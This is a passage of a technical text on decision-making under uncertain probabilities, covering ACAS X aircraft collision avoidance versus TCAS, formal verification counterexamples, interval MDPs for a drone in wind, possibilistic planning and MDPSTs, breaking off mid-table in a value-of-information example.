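When rates drift, old records become misleading. Suppose a corridor had a failure rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 drives, and new furniture raises it to 3 per cent. After another 1,000 drives, the average over the whole log is only 1.2 per cent. An estimate from the last 500 drives would be about right on average, but with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Using fewer recent drives makes the estimate respond faster to changes but also makes it less steady, so the best number depends on how often the building changes. According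 to Hanheide, a later version of FreMEn gives more weight to recent records.

A robot that acts on its estimates can also stop collecting the data that would correct them. If an edge has a few early failures, the robot avoids it, and the low estimate remains even after someone has removed the obstacle. The information robot in Vienna reduced this problem by dividing its effort equally between places where it expected people to use its screen and places where it was uncertain. A navigation planner that always takes the route with the highest estimated success rate doesn't explore uncertain routes in this way, so its engineers have to schedule occasional drives along the routes it avoids.

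## Aircraft collision avoidance built on recorded flights

Airliners collide too rarely for engineers to estimate collision rates from logs, as they did with the failure rates of the service robots in the previous section. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) expect one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, so jets would have to fly some 300 million hours without a collision to show that a new system does at least as well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nevertheless based its new collision avoidance system, ACAS X, on an MDP. Its developers used recordings of ordinary flights, which are plentiful, to simulate how the movements of two aircraft can combine into a collision.

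### The older system and its single predicted path

Regulators require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry an older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance, direction and altitude. If one of them becomes a threat, TCAS gives the pilots an *advisory*, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "do not descend" but never an instruction to turn.

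*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS extends the present paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it calculates a standard climb and a standard descent for a pilot who reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. TCAS thus plans with nominal effects, and many hand-written rules allow for sensor errors and pilots who react differently.

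The rules did not cover every case. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, which the system did not reverse. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

TCAS also alerts pilots when nothing is wrong. In more than four years of US records, 51 per cent of advisories involved aircraft intentionally flying 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart vertically.

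*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) compares three ways to predict an encounter. A nominal method follows the most likely paths, a worst-case method searches for any possible path that ends in a collision, and a probabilistic method weights all paths by their likelihood. According to the paper, worst-case methods can cause too many alerts, which may send an aircraft towards a third aircraft or teach pilots to ignore advisories.

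They also describe the worst-case method as a probabilistic method that gives every path equal weight. This confuses an unweighted list of paths with a uniform distribution over them, as in the small grid example.

### A table computed backwards from the collision

The first model in the 2011 report, a forerunner of ACAS X, describes an encounter by five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the state of the current advisory, including the seconds until the pilot obeys it. A grid over these variables has 8.7 million states. The system can issue no advisory or advise a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. It can later reverse this advisory or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute.

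Until the pilot starts to obey an advisory, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random. The program uses five cases for each second. In one case, with probability 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In each of the other four, with probability 1/6, one of the two aircraft accelerates either up or down.

The aim is to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This event carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first advisory or a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening, while each second without an advisory gives a reward of 0.0001. A first advisory is therefore worth giving if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by a little more than one percentage point.

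The program solves the Bellman equation by dynamic programming, working backwards in time. It starts with the states in which no time is left, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. For each state with one second left, it adds the cost of each action to the average cost of the states that may follow, and stores the results in a table. It repeats this for two seconds, and so on up to 40. The whole computation takes less than a minute on one processor core. The aircraft carries the finished table and looks up the action with the lowest cost every second.

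In one simulated encounter, the table gives an expected cost of 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advises a descent. The aircraft pass 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS advises a climb and reverses it ten seconds later, and the aircraft pass 94 feet apart vertically.

Sensors do not measure the state exactly, so the problem is strictly a partially observable MDP. As an approximation, the system assigns a probability to each state that fits the measurements, averages the table's costs over these states using those probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest average. This ignores any uncertainty that will remain after the next step. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect the approximation to work well here because the choice of advisory hardly affects how much information the sensors provide.

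The table sometimes called for waiting before issuing an advisory, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. If the aircraft are at nearly the same height and some time remains, it can be best to wait until it is clearer which one will end up higher, because an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way.

The table also never gave a first advisory in the last five seconds, because the model wrongly assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react. Quicker reactions had zero probability, so a late advisory seemed useless. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then tried models in which the pilot starts to obey a first advisory with probability 1/6 at each step. The average delay is still five seconds, but some pilots react at once and 13 per cent have not reacted after ten seconds.

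### Measured numbers and chosen numbers

Much of the recorded data went into testing the table, and the 2011 table itself relied largely on assumed values:

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Flight paths in realistic test encounters | nine months of US radar records |
| Replayed encounters (2012 tests) | radar records of over 100,000 encounters with TCAS alerts |
| Random vertical acceleration in the table's model | assumed: standard deviation of 3 or 8 feet per second squared |
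| Pilot's delay | assumed: five seconds, either exactly or on average |
| Costs of advisories and near-collisions | chosen by the developers |

The realistic test encounters came from an *encounter model*, a statistical model that generates pairs of flight paths resembling recorded ones. It links 16 variables, such as the class of airspace, the type of aircraft and the initial speed, and describes how turn rates and vertical speeds change over time. The radar data set contained 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while earlier models had used a few thousand encounters at most (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The radar records contain very few near-collisions, but they show how often aircraft turn, climb and level off, and simulation can combine these movements in millions of ways. The estimate of collision risk depends on whether the model combines them realistically.

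Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily". For the 2012 version, experts from several organisations went through six rounds of examining the simulated results, setting priorities for changes, having the logic modified and running the tests again. They judged matters that radar cannot measure, such as how many needless alerts pilots will accept before losing trust in the system.

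### Results against TCAS

In one million simulated head-on encounters, there were 3 near-collisions with the first table and 169 with TCAS. The table also gave about 30 per cent fewer alerts. But these encounters followed the same model of random acceleration the program used to compute the table, and many were on course for a near-collision from the start.

A later version of the table also covered horizontal movement. With the radar-based encounter model and realistic sensor errors, it had about 70 near-collisions per million encounters, compared with 143 for TCAS. It gave an alert in 20 per cent of encounters, compared with 50 per cent for TCAS, but strengthened its advice in 11 per cent of encounters, compared with 1 per cent.

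The 2012 version reduced the risk of a near-collision by 47 per cent relative to TCAS. Without any system, the risk would have been about 21 times as high as with ACAS X and 11 times as high as with TCAS. (The article also gives an improvement of 54 per cent, but by its own figures that is the share of TCAS's risk that remains.) The overall alert rate fell by 40 per cent, though not in every situation:

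| Situation | Alerts from TCAS | Alerts from ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Planned vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model behind the table did not include parallel approaches. Two aircraft landing side by side fly close together on purpose and seldom turn towards each other. A probability that is accurate for air traffic as a whole can be badly wrong for these aircraft. The developers considered a separate table for this procedure.

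The experts ran each trial version on every kind of test data before deciding what to change. If the final comparison used the same encounters, as seems likely, its figures may make ACAS X look somewhat better than it is, because the experts had already used those encounters to choose changes.

### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested how much errors in the model matter. They computed a table for random accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, then simulated aircraft with standard deviations from 0 to 15. Performance got worse when the simulated value exceeded 8, but the table did better than TCAS at every value. Assuming too much randomness led to more alerts and fewer near-collisions.

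A harder test replaced random acceleration with the radar-based encounter model, whose structure is quite different. In these encounters, TCAS had a near-collision rate of 1.13 per cent and the table, at its best setting, had a rate of 0.09 per cent with almost the same number of alerts. The model's errors probably do limited damage because the system reassesses the situation every second. If the intruder climbs when the model predicted level flight, the next lookup starts from the intruder's new position.

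The researchers also computed a table that was robust to errors in the model. For each action in each state, they used whichever of three possible values for the random acceleration gave the highest expected cost. The near-collision rate fell to 0.03 per cent, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93 to 96 per cent. Interval MDPs, which give each probability a range, apply the same worst-case idea more generally.

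Raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 in this robust table increased the near-collision rate tenfold, to 0.29 per cent, and reduced alerts to 83 per cent. Radar data cannot determine which penalty is right. Better probabilities help predict the results of each penalty, but people still have to choose between those results.

A table computed for pilots who always react after exactly five seconds also allowed more near-collisions when simulated pilots behaved differently. Tables computed for varying delays were less sensitive to differences in pilot behavior. But the models behind these tables still left out pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises, as one crew did at Überlingen. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies of such systems have considered sensor errors and variation among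 pilots only to a limited extent.

### Checking the table without probabilities

Simulation can miss a dangerous state that rarely occurs in the test encounters. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore checks ACAS X against a second model, which limits what the aircraft can do but gives no probabilities. In this model, the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal velocity. The pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit during the reaction time, and must then accelerate towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a given rate.

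They call an advisory *safe* if following it prevents a near-collision on every path that these limits allow. There are infinitely many such paths, but for a climb it is enough to check the lowest one. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft has a vertical speed of v, the advised speed is V (above v) and the minimum acceleration is a, then the lowest possible gain in height after t seconds is

```
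v · t + a · t² / 2             until the aircraft reaches speed V
V · t − (V − v)² / (2a)        after that
```

If an intruder stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally, it is also far enough below every other permitted path. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion and discrete decisions. They then extended the proof to cover delayed reactions.

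Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the system advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) with an acceleration of g/4. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, then by the formula the advisory is safe if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot might instead accelerate downwards at g/6 during those five seconds, the advisory has to come at least 18.4 seconds before that point. Setting such limits in an unweighted model doesn't require frequencies, but somebody still has to choose them, and the choice can greatly change how early the advisory has to come.

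The designers of ACAS X found this definition too strict. The system often begins with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it only if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a *safeable* advisory as one that is safe or that later advisories can still make safe. This allows for a policy that reacts to what happens, whereas the first definition judges an advisory as if the pilot had to follow it forever.

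### The counterexamples

Run 13, the version checked, has a much larger table, with 648 billion combinations of values. A cluster of ten computers took about eight days to check them for 16 combinations of delays and accelerations. A *counterexample* is a state in which the table's advisory fails the test but another advisory passes.

Under the strict definition, they found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force. In many of the counterexamples they simulated, later advisories from the full system prevented the near-collision. Under the safeable definition, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory met that definition. These states do not count as counterexamples, so assuming slower pilots sometimes lowers the count because fewer states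 have an advisory that meets it.

One strict counterexample starts 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet above it, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both keep to these rates, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is not to climb. If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of g/4 and the intruder keeps descending at the same rate, the vertical gap when they meet is only about 30 feet, so following the advisory causes the near-collision.

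In one safeable counterexample, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to keep descending. By the time a second advisory takes effect, neither the strongest descent nor a climb can prevent a near-collision. An initial advisory to stop descending or to climb would have left a safe option.

The ACAS X team had already found the first problem in simulations and was correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues turned safeable counterexamples into short encounters and gave them to the designers for testing and tuning. The designers tolerated some strict counterexamples to avoid disturbing pilots too early. One argument for tolerating them was that an aircraft in a steep climb or descent may be more likely to level off than to continue. The unweighted model cannot be used to check this claim because it does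 not represent probabilities.

For the same reason, the number of counterexamples does not measure danger. Even 899 million states are only 0.14 per cent of the table, but they might occur in a far smaller share of encounters, or a larger one, because the table's grid covers rare and common situations alike. Estimating how often they occur requires an encounter model.

### Designing with one model and checking with the other

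Engineers could use the MDP to weigh a small risk of collision against the nuisance of an alert, which they cannot do with a worst-case model. They could find bad advice with the unweighted model without knowing how often the situation arises. That model's conditions are also formulas with adjustable limits, so engineers can reuse them for a new table or an aircraft that climbs more slowly.

Developers could go further and remove unsafe actions before solving the MDP, as Tumato's formula for permitted actions would do. The strict definition would rule out much of the waiting that keeps alerts rare. The safeable definition would work better, but the system would still need a rule for the billions of states in which no advisory meets that definition. An MDP that minimises the probability of a near-collision could provide that rule.

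The check assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that flies straight. It also covers only the points of the grid, whereas the real system interpolates between them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticises earlier analyses for such severe restrictions, which limit how useful the guarantees are in real encounters.

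ACAS X has since become a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists ACAS Xa for commercial aircraft, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility.

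## A drone in uncertain wind, planned with ranges of probabilities

An *interval MDP* gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value, which extends the worst-case reasoning behind the robust collision avoidance table. It is a kind of *robust MDP*, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes as a set of MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities. The planner usually judges a policy by how well it does in the worst MDP of the set.

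Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, used interval MDPs to plan a drone's flight through turbulence with an unknown distribution. They built on a shorter paper by Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*. They wanted a policy that gave the drone at least a 0.75 probability of reaching a target area within 64 time steps without entering an unsafe area. The drone and the wind were simulated. The wind came from the Dryden gust model, a standard mathematical model of turbulence, but the planner received only samples of the wind. Samples from real flights could be used instead.

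### From continuous flight to a finite model

The state consists of six numbers, the drone's position and velocity in each of three directions. Without wind, the motion in each direction follows the rule

```
position  ←  position + velocity + u / 2
velocity  ←  velocity + u
```

where the control u lies between −4 and 4. One value of u cannot set both the position and the velocity, so the planner combines two time steps into one move. A drone at rest can then travel 4 units and stop again by applying u = 4 followed by u = −4. The whole flight has 32 such moves.

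Badings and colleagues divided the relevant part of the state space into 25,515 regions and added one state for everything outside, which counts as failure. Each region has an action that aims for its centre. The drone may use this action from another region only if, in still air, it could reach the centre from every point in that region. Wind shifts the drone away from the centre, but the shift does not depend on where in the region the drone started. All points in a region therefore have the same transition probabilities, and a policy has the same chance of success in the finite model as in the continuous one. This accuracy requires leaving out many manoeuvres the drone could perform.

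The wind's effect does not depend on the state, so the program can use the same samples for every action. To estimate where an action leads, it shifts all the samples to the target point and counts how many land in each region. One set of samples provides estimates for up to 651 million probabilities, whereas a service robot needs separate records for every edge of its map.

### A range for each probability

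If k of N samples land in a region, the ordinary estimate of its probability is k/N. Badings and colleagues instead compute a range that contains the true probability with a confidence of 1 − β. They derive it from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with random samples, but the result only requires counting:

```
lower limit p:   chance of k or more hits in N samples, if the probability is p  =  β / (2N)
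upper limit p:   chance of k or fewer hits in N samples, if the probability is p  =  β / (2N)
```

The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = N. If the true probability were below the range, k or more hits would be very unlikely, and if it were above the range, k or fewer hits would be very unlikely. These ranges are much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities near 0 or 1, and slightly wider for probabilities near one half.

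These intervals are still wider than necessary. For a fixed region, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses β/2 instead of β/(2N), is also valid. With β = 0.01 and 3,200 samples, it would be a little over half as wide.

### One move against the worst case

Let V(s, k) be the highest chance of success that the planner can guarantee from state s with k moves left. It is 1 in the target area and 0 in an unsafe one. In all other states it is 0 if no moves are left, and otherwise

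```
V(s, k)  =  max over a  of  min over P in R(s, a)  of  Σ P(s′) · V(s′, k − 1)
```

R(s, a) contains every probability distribution that fits the ranges for action a in state s. The planner assumes that an opponent will respond to each action by picking the worst distribution in R(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest value under that assumption. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a long introduction to the subject, relates such models to two-player games.

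Suppose that a move towards a gap between two buildings keeps the drone on course in 80 per cent of the samples, blows it off course in 15 per cent and blows it into a wall in 5 per cent. The chances of success afterwards are 0.95, 0.60 and 0. With β = 0.01, the formulas above give these ranges:

| Outcome | Range from 100 samples | Worst case | Range from 3,200 samples | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
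| On course | 0.613–0.925 | 0.613 | 0.766–0.832 | 0.766 |
| Off course | 0.046–0.327 | 0.197 | 0.122–0.181 | 0.164 |
| Into a wall | 0.004–0.190 | 0.190 | 0.034–0.070 | 0.070 |

To find the worst case, the program first assigns each of the three outcomes its lower limit. For 100 samples, these limits add up to 0.663, which leaves 0.337 to distribute. The program adds 0.186 to the worst outcome, hitting the wall, which brings it to its upper limit. The remaining 0.151 goes to the next worst outcome, off course. The value of the move is then 0.613 · 0.95 + 0.197 · 0.60, or about 0.70. An ordinary MDP that used the observed shares would give 0.85. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed value rises to 0.83.

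The number of samples can therefore change the policy. If a detour succeeds with probability 0.78 regardless of the wind, the robust planner takes the detour when it has 100 samples and flies through the gap when it has 3,200. A planner that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities flies through the gap in both cases.

Badings and colleagues solve the equation with the most favourable probabilities as well as the worst. If even the most favourable result is below 0.75, more samples will not help and the program stops. If 0.75 lies between the two results, the program doubles the number of samples and repeats the calculation.

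### What more samples changed

For the drone, the program started with 25 samples and went up to 12,800. The guaranteed chance of success reached 0.75 at 3,200 samples. Badings and colleagues tested every policy on 10,000 simulated flights, and none succeeded less often than guaranteed. Each round of calculation took between 80 seconds and 13 minutes.

They also planned with an ordinary MDP that had the same regions and actions but used k/N for each probability. Its policies succeeded much less often in simulation than the MDP predicted. As with the service robots, a planner that picks the route with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

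The drone took a short, narrow passage in light turbulence and a longer, safer way round in heavy turbulence.

The results for a spacecraft that has to dock with another one show in more detail how the guarantee tightens. Badings and colleagues report the guaranteed and simulated chances of success for the usual disturbances and for disturbances with ten times the variance:

| Samples | Usual: guaranteed | Usual: simulated | Stronger: guaranteed | Stronger: simulated |
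|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

With the usual disturbances, the policy based on 25 samples already succeeded in practically every run. Using 1,600 samples hardly changed how well the spacecraft docked, but it raised the probability of success that the engineers could guarantee from 44 to 98 per cent. Finding a good policy may thus take far less data than proving that it is good.

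Another experiment compared the method with StocHy, a program that also builds interval MDPs but needs the exact distribution of the noise. On a room-heating problem, the method's guarantees from 12,800 samples were similar to StocHy's, though slightly higher near the target temperature and slightly lower near the edge of the model.

### Gaps in the guarantee

For the drone, Badings and colleagues set β to 0.01, so each range taken alone has a confidence of 99 per cent. The guarantee for the policy, however, requires all the ranges to be correct at once. Their theorem limits the chance that at least one is wrong to β times the number of different ranges. With up to 651 million ranges, this limit is about 6.5 million. A probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the drone at this setting. (Their tighter count for uniform grids would still leave the limit above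 250.)

They do set β for the whole model in another experiment, in which one satellite approaches a second and avoids a third. Setting β = 7.86 · 10⁻⁹ gives an overall confidence of 95 per cent. The guaranteed chance of success was 0.56, and the simulated chance was 0.74.

For the drone, an overall confidence of 95 per cent would require β to be about 7.7 · 10⁻¹¹. The ranges widen only slowly as β falls. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, they would be about 1.4 times as wide as the published ones, so the drone would probably need about 6,400 samples instead of 3,200 for the same guarantee. The program also tries up to ten sample sizes and stops at the first that passes, which raises the chance of a false pass. Dividing β by another ten would correct for this and widen the ranges only slightly.

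The program also sets the probability of any region where no sample lands to exactly zero, although the formula gives such a region a range from 0 to about 0.4 per cent when N is 3,200. This is the same mistake as leaving drops out of the gripper's model because the log contains none.

The published model sizes show that the drone's model was missing more than half of the possible outcomes when it was built from 25 samples. It had 9.5 million transitions, or about 8 outcomes for each action in each region, compared with 24 million, or about 20 outcomes each, with 12,800 samples. From 3,200 to 12,800 samples, the number of transitions grew by only 1.2 per cent, so few outcomes were still missing at the size that first passed the test. A cautious modeller could add a "somewhere else" outcome, count it as a failure and set a small upper limit on its probability. If this limit were 0.1 per cent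 per move, the guarantee for 32 moves would fall by at most about 3 percentage points.

Ranges are also unreliable when the samples come from different weather than the flight. The method assumes that the wind's effects on different moves are independent and that their distribution never changes. Badings and colleagues call the assumption of a fixed distribution questionable in practice. An engineer who records 12,800 gusts on calm days gets narrow ranges that are wrong on a stormy day. Real gusts can also last for several moves, and a policy computed under the independence assumption may then fail more often than its guarantee allows.

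The method also requires knowing exactly how the drone responds to its controls, which includes knowing its mass. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) extends the method to systems whose parameters are known only to lie within a range.

### Why the ranges are independent

The equation lets the opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for each action in each state. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, allows the planner to find the worst case for one state without considering the others, and so to work backwards from the end of the flight as in an ordinary MDP. Without it, the opponent's choice in one state may restrict its choices in others, so the planner has to consider them together. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the general problem is then NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

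Independence can make the guarantee far too low. Suppose that the drone has to fly through two gaps. On 40 per cent of moves there is a gust from the west or the east, and the share of moves with a west gust, q, lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A west gust ruins the flight at the first gap and an east gust ruins it at the second. The chance of success is

```
(1 − q) · (1 − (0.4 − q))  =  (1 − q) · (0.6 + q)
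```

If q is the same at both gaps, the drone's chance of getting through both is never below 0.63. An interval MDP with independent ranges allows q to be 0.3 at the first gap and 0.1 at the second, so it guarantees only 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49. Given a detour that succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the planner would choose the detour, even though flying through the gaps is better for every possible value of q.

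When errors in the same direction do harm in every cell, letting the drift probabilities vary independently between cells barely raises the worst-case failure rate. On the small grid, suppose the engineer knows only that each drift has a probability between 0.005 and 0.05. The route through m then has a worst-case failure rate of about 0.5 per cent, whether or not the drift probability has to be the same in all cells.

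The drone's ranges all come from the same wind samples, so their errors are related. If the samples contain too few gusts from the west, the estimates for every action are wrong in the same way. The interval MDP does not account for this, which probably explains part of the difference between its guarantees and the simulated success rates.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, keep such connections by writing the transition probabilities as formulas with shared parameters, such as q above. They estimate a region that contains the parameters, which gives substantially tighter results than separate ranges. The resulting model is hard to solve exactly, so they enclose the region in simpler shapes that keep the guarantee valid. However, the modeller has to know the formulas. If the wind between tall buildings differs from the wind above them,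 using a single q for both is wrong and makes the tighter guarantee invalid.

### Two ends of one scale

The interval MDP includes both main models of uncertain actions as special cases. If every range has zero width, it is an ordinary MDP. If every listed outcome has a range from 0 to 1, it is a non-deterministic model with no fairness assumption, and the opponent can give any outcome a probability of 1 at every visit. With no time limit, the guaranteed chance of success is then 1 for a strong plan and 0 for every other policy, even a strong cyclic one, because the opponent can make every retry fail.

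If every listed outcome has a probability of at least some ε > 0, fairness holds again, and a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal with probability 1. The proof given for the small grid still works with ε as the smallest probability, even if the probabilities change during the run. The lower limit rules out the gripper that wears out so fast that it may fail forever.

For the part-fetching robot, a pick-up takes 10 seconds, the fork takes 30 and the shelf has a rim. The range for the gripper's success rate then determines which tool a planner chooses if it minimises the worst expected time:

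| Range for the success rate | Longest expected time with the gripper | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | 11 seconds | gripper |
| 0.5 to 1 | 20 seconds | gripper |
| 0.1 to 1 | 100 seconds | fork |
| 0 to 1 | unlimited | fork |

An engineer who is sure that the gripper works at least half the time can make this choice without a better estimate. An engineer who knows only that the probability of success is between 0.1 and 1 can conclude that the gripper will eventually succeed, but not that it is faster.

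Whether fairness holds can therefore depend on how researchers compute the ranges. Badings and colleagues' formula gives a positive lower limit to every outcome that appears in the samples. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin from every estimate, so the lower limit for a rare outcome can be zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar difference between two ways of building the model. If the system is linear and only the noise is unknown, the lower limits are positive given enough samples. If the system's response is also unknown, the method must include transitions that appear in no sample, and their lower limit is zero.

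### Ranking outcomes by plausibility

*Possibilistic planning* needs less information than planning with probability ranges. The modeller only ranks outcomes on a scale such as "normal", "unusual" and "exceptional", and every action must have at least one normal outcome. A sequence of events is as plausible as its least plausible step. A cautious planner looks for the policy whose most plausible failure is as implausible as possible.

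Without the rim, a drop might be exceptional, so any policy that uses the gripper can fail in an exceptional case. The fork never fails, so the planner chooses the fork. If the fork could jam permanently, and this were unusual rather than exceptional, the planner would choose the gripper. The planner needs only a ranking of the two failures by likelihood, not a probability for either.

The rule for sequences discards useful information, though. On the small grid, the route along the edge can fail after one drift, while the route through m fails only after two. A drift is ranked "unusual", and so are both failures, because repeating an unusual event does not make the sequence less plausible on this scale. Possibilistic planning therefore treats the two routes as equal, although the edge route fails 35 times as often when each drift has a probability of 5 per cent. Counting faults, as Jensen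 and colleagues do, distinguishes between them. Ranking is least suitable when risk builds up from many small events, and most suitable when a single serious event decides the result.

### Probabilities for sets of outcomes

Sometimes an engineer can measure part of the uncertainty but not the rest. A weather station may record how often gusts occur but not which way they will push the drone between buildings. Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2007), in *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty*, describe a model for such cases, called an MDPST. An action leads to various sets of states, each with a known probability, but the states within a set have no probabilities. For the chance of success, the Bellman equation becomes

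```
V(s)  =  max over a  of  Σ m(K | s, a) · ( min over s′ in K  of  V(s′) )
```

where m(K | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to set K. The planner takes an average over the sets and the worst case within each.

Suppose the drone stays on course 90 per cent of the time and has a 0.95 chance of success from there. In the other 10 per cent, a gust pushes it either towards open ground, where its chance of success is 0.90, or towards a wall, where it is 0.40. In the worst case, every gust pushes it towards the wall, and its overall chance of success is 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.40 = 0.895. A non-deterministic model would guarantee only 0.40. Assuming that both directions are equally likely would give 0.92, but nobody has measured how often each occurs.

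Trevizan and colleagues show that both main models are extreme cases of the MDPST. If every set contains one state, the model is an MDP. If an action has a single set with probability 1, its outcomes are unweighted. Iocchi and colleagues' planner for the football goalkeeper uses a simpler mixture, in which each action has either probabilities or unweighted outcomes, whereas an action in the MDPST can have both.

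The MDPST is also a special kind of robust MDP. In the example, the probabilities of being pushed towards the wall and towards open ground can each be anything from 0 to 0.1, but they must add up to 0.1. If separate ranges also allowed the chance of staying on course to vary, the two would no longer have to add up to 0.1, and the guarantee would be lower.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) uses the same idea to describe continuous systems more accurately. In its models, called SMDPs, an action leads to each group of regions with a fixed probability, but the model doesn't specify which region within the group is reached. SMDPs gave tighter guarantees than interval MDPs, and planning with them took a similar amount of computation. These results apply when engineers know the system's equations and noise. When they have only samples, the paper suggests that another model, which uses probability ranges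 for overlapping groups, may work better.

### Learning ranges when more is unknown

Badings and colleagues knew how the drone moves and had to learn only the wind. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn an interval MDP without knowing the equations of motion. They need records of states, controls and next states, and somebody has to supply an upper bound on the system's *Lipschitz constant*. The constant limits how much the result of a control can change when the starting state changes slightly, so an observation at one point also gives information about nearby points. If the upper bound is too low, the ranges can miss the true probabilities, and if it is too high, they become needlessly wide.

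Until recently, engineers had to write much of the software for such methods themselves. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that learns interval MDPs from data and computes policies for them. Its developers knew of no earlier general-purpose tool for this task.

A robot can also update its ranges as it works. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of learning from records: estimating a single value for each probability, calculating ranges with a stated confidence, and adjusting the modeller's own ranges as data arrive. All three approach the true values if the robot keeps observing every transition, but only the ranges with a stated confidence come with a guarantee after a limited number of observations. The modeller's initial ranges are more useful at the start, when there is little data, but their accuracy depends on the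 modeller's judgement, as with an expert's guess.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) criticises methods based on sets of models because they need a lot of data and often give loose guarantees. Its alternative treats each complete run as one sample instead of estimating transition probabilities. It chooses a policy from a selection of the runs and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of runs selected. In a test with one state variable, a run failed if its cost exceeded a set limit. With 128 sampled runs, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate was 29 per cent on average and the actual rate was 16 per cent. This guarantee applies to one policy for one task, whereas with an interval MDP, engineers can move the drone's target and plan again with the same probability ranges, provided that the new target fits the grid.

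## Deciding whether to measure a failure rate

The drone's planner could easily double its number of wind samples because the wind was simulated. In a factory, every failure used in an estimate takes time or money. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning a quantity before deciding, compared with deciding now. Measuring a failure rate is worthwhile if this gain outweighs the time and money spent on the trials.

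### An invented loading decision

Suppose a robot puts parts into a machine (the example and its numbers are invented). If the robot loads a part directly, the machine jams with an unknown probability q, and a jam delays work by 60 minutes. Careful loading takes 2 minutes longer but never jams the machine. Jams add an average delay of 60 · q minutes per directly loaded part, so direct loading is faster on average when q is below 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent.

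An engineer believes that q is either 1 per cent or 10 per cent and considers the two equally likely. The average costs per part, in minutes, are:

| | q = 1% | q = 10% | Average |
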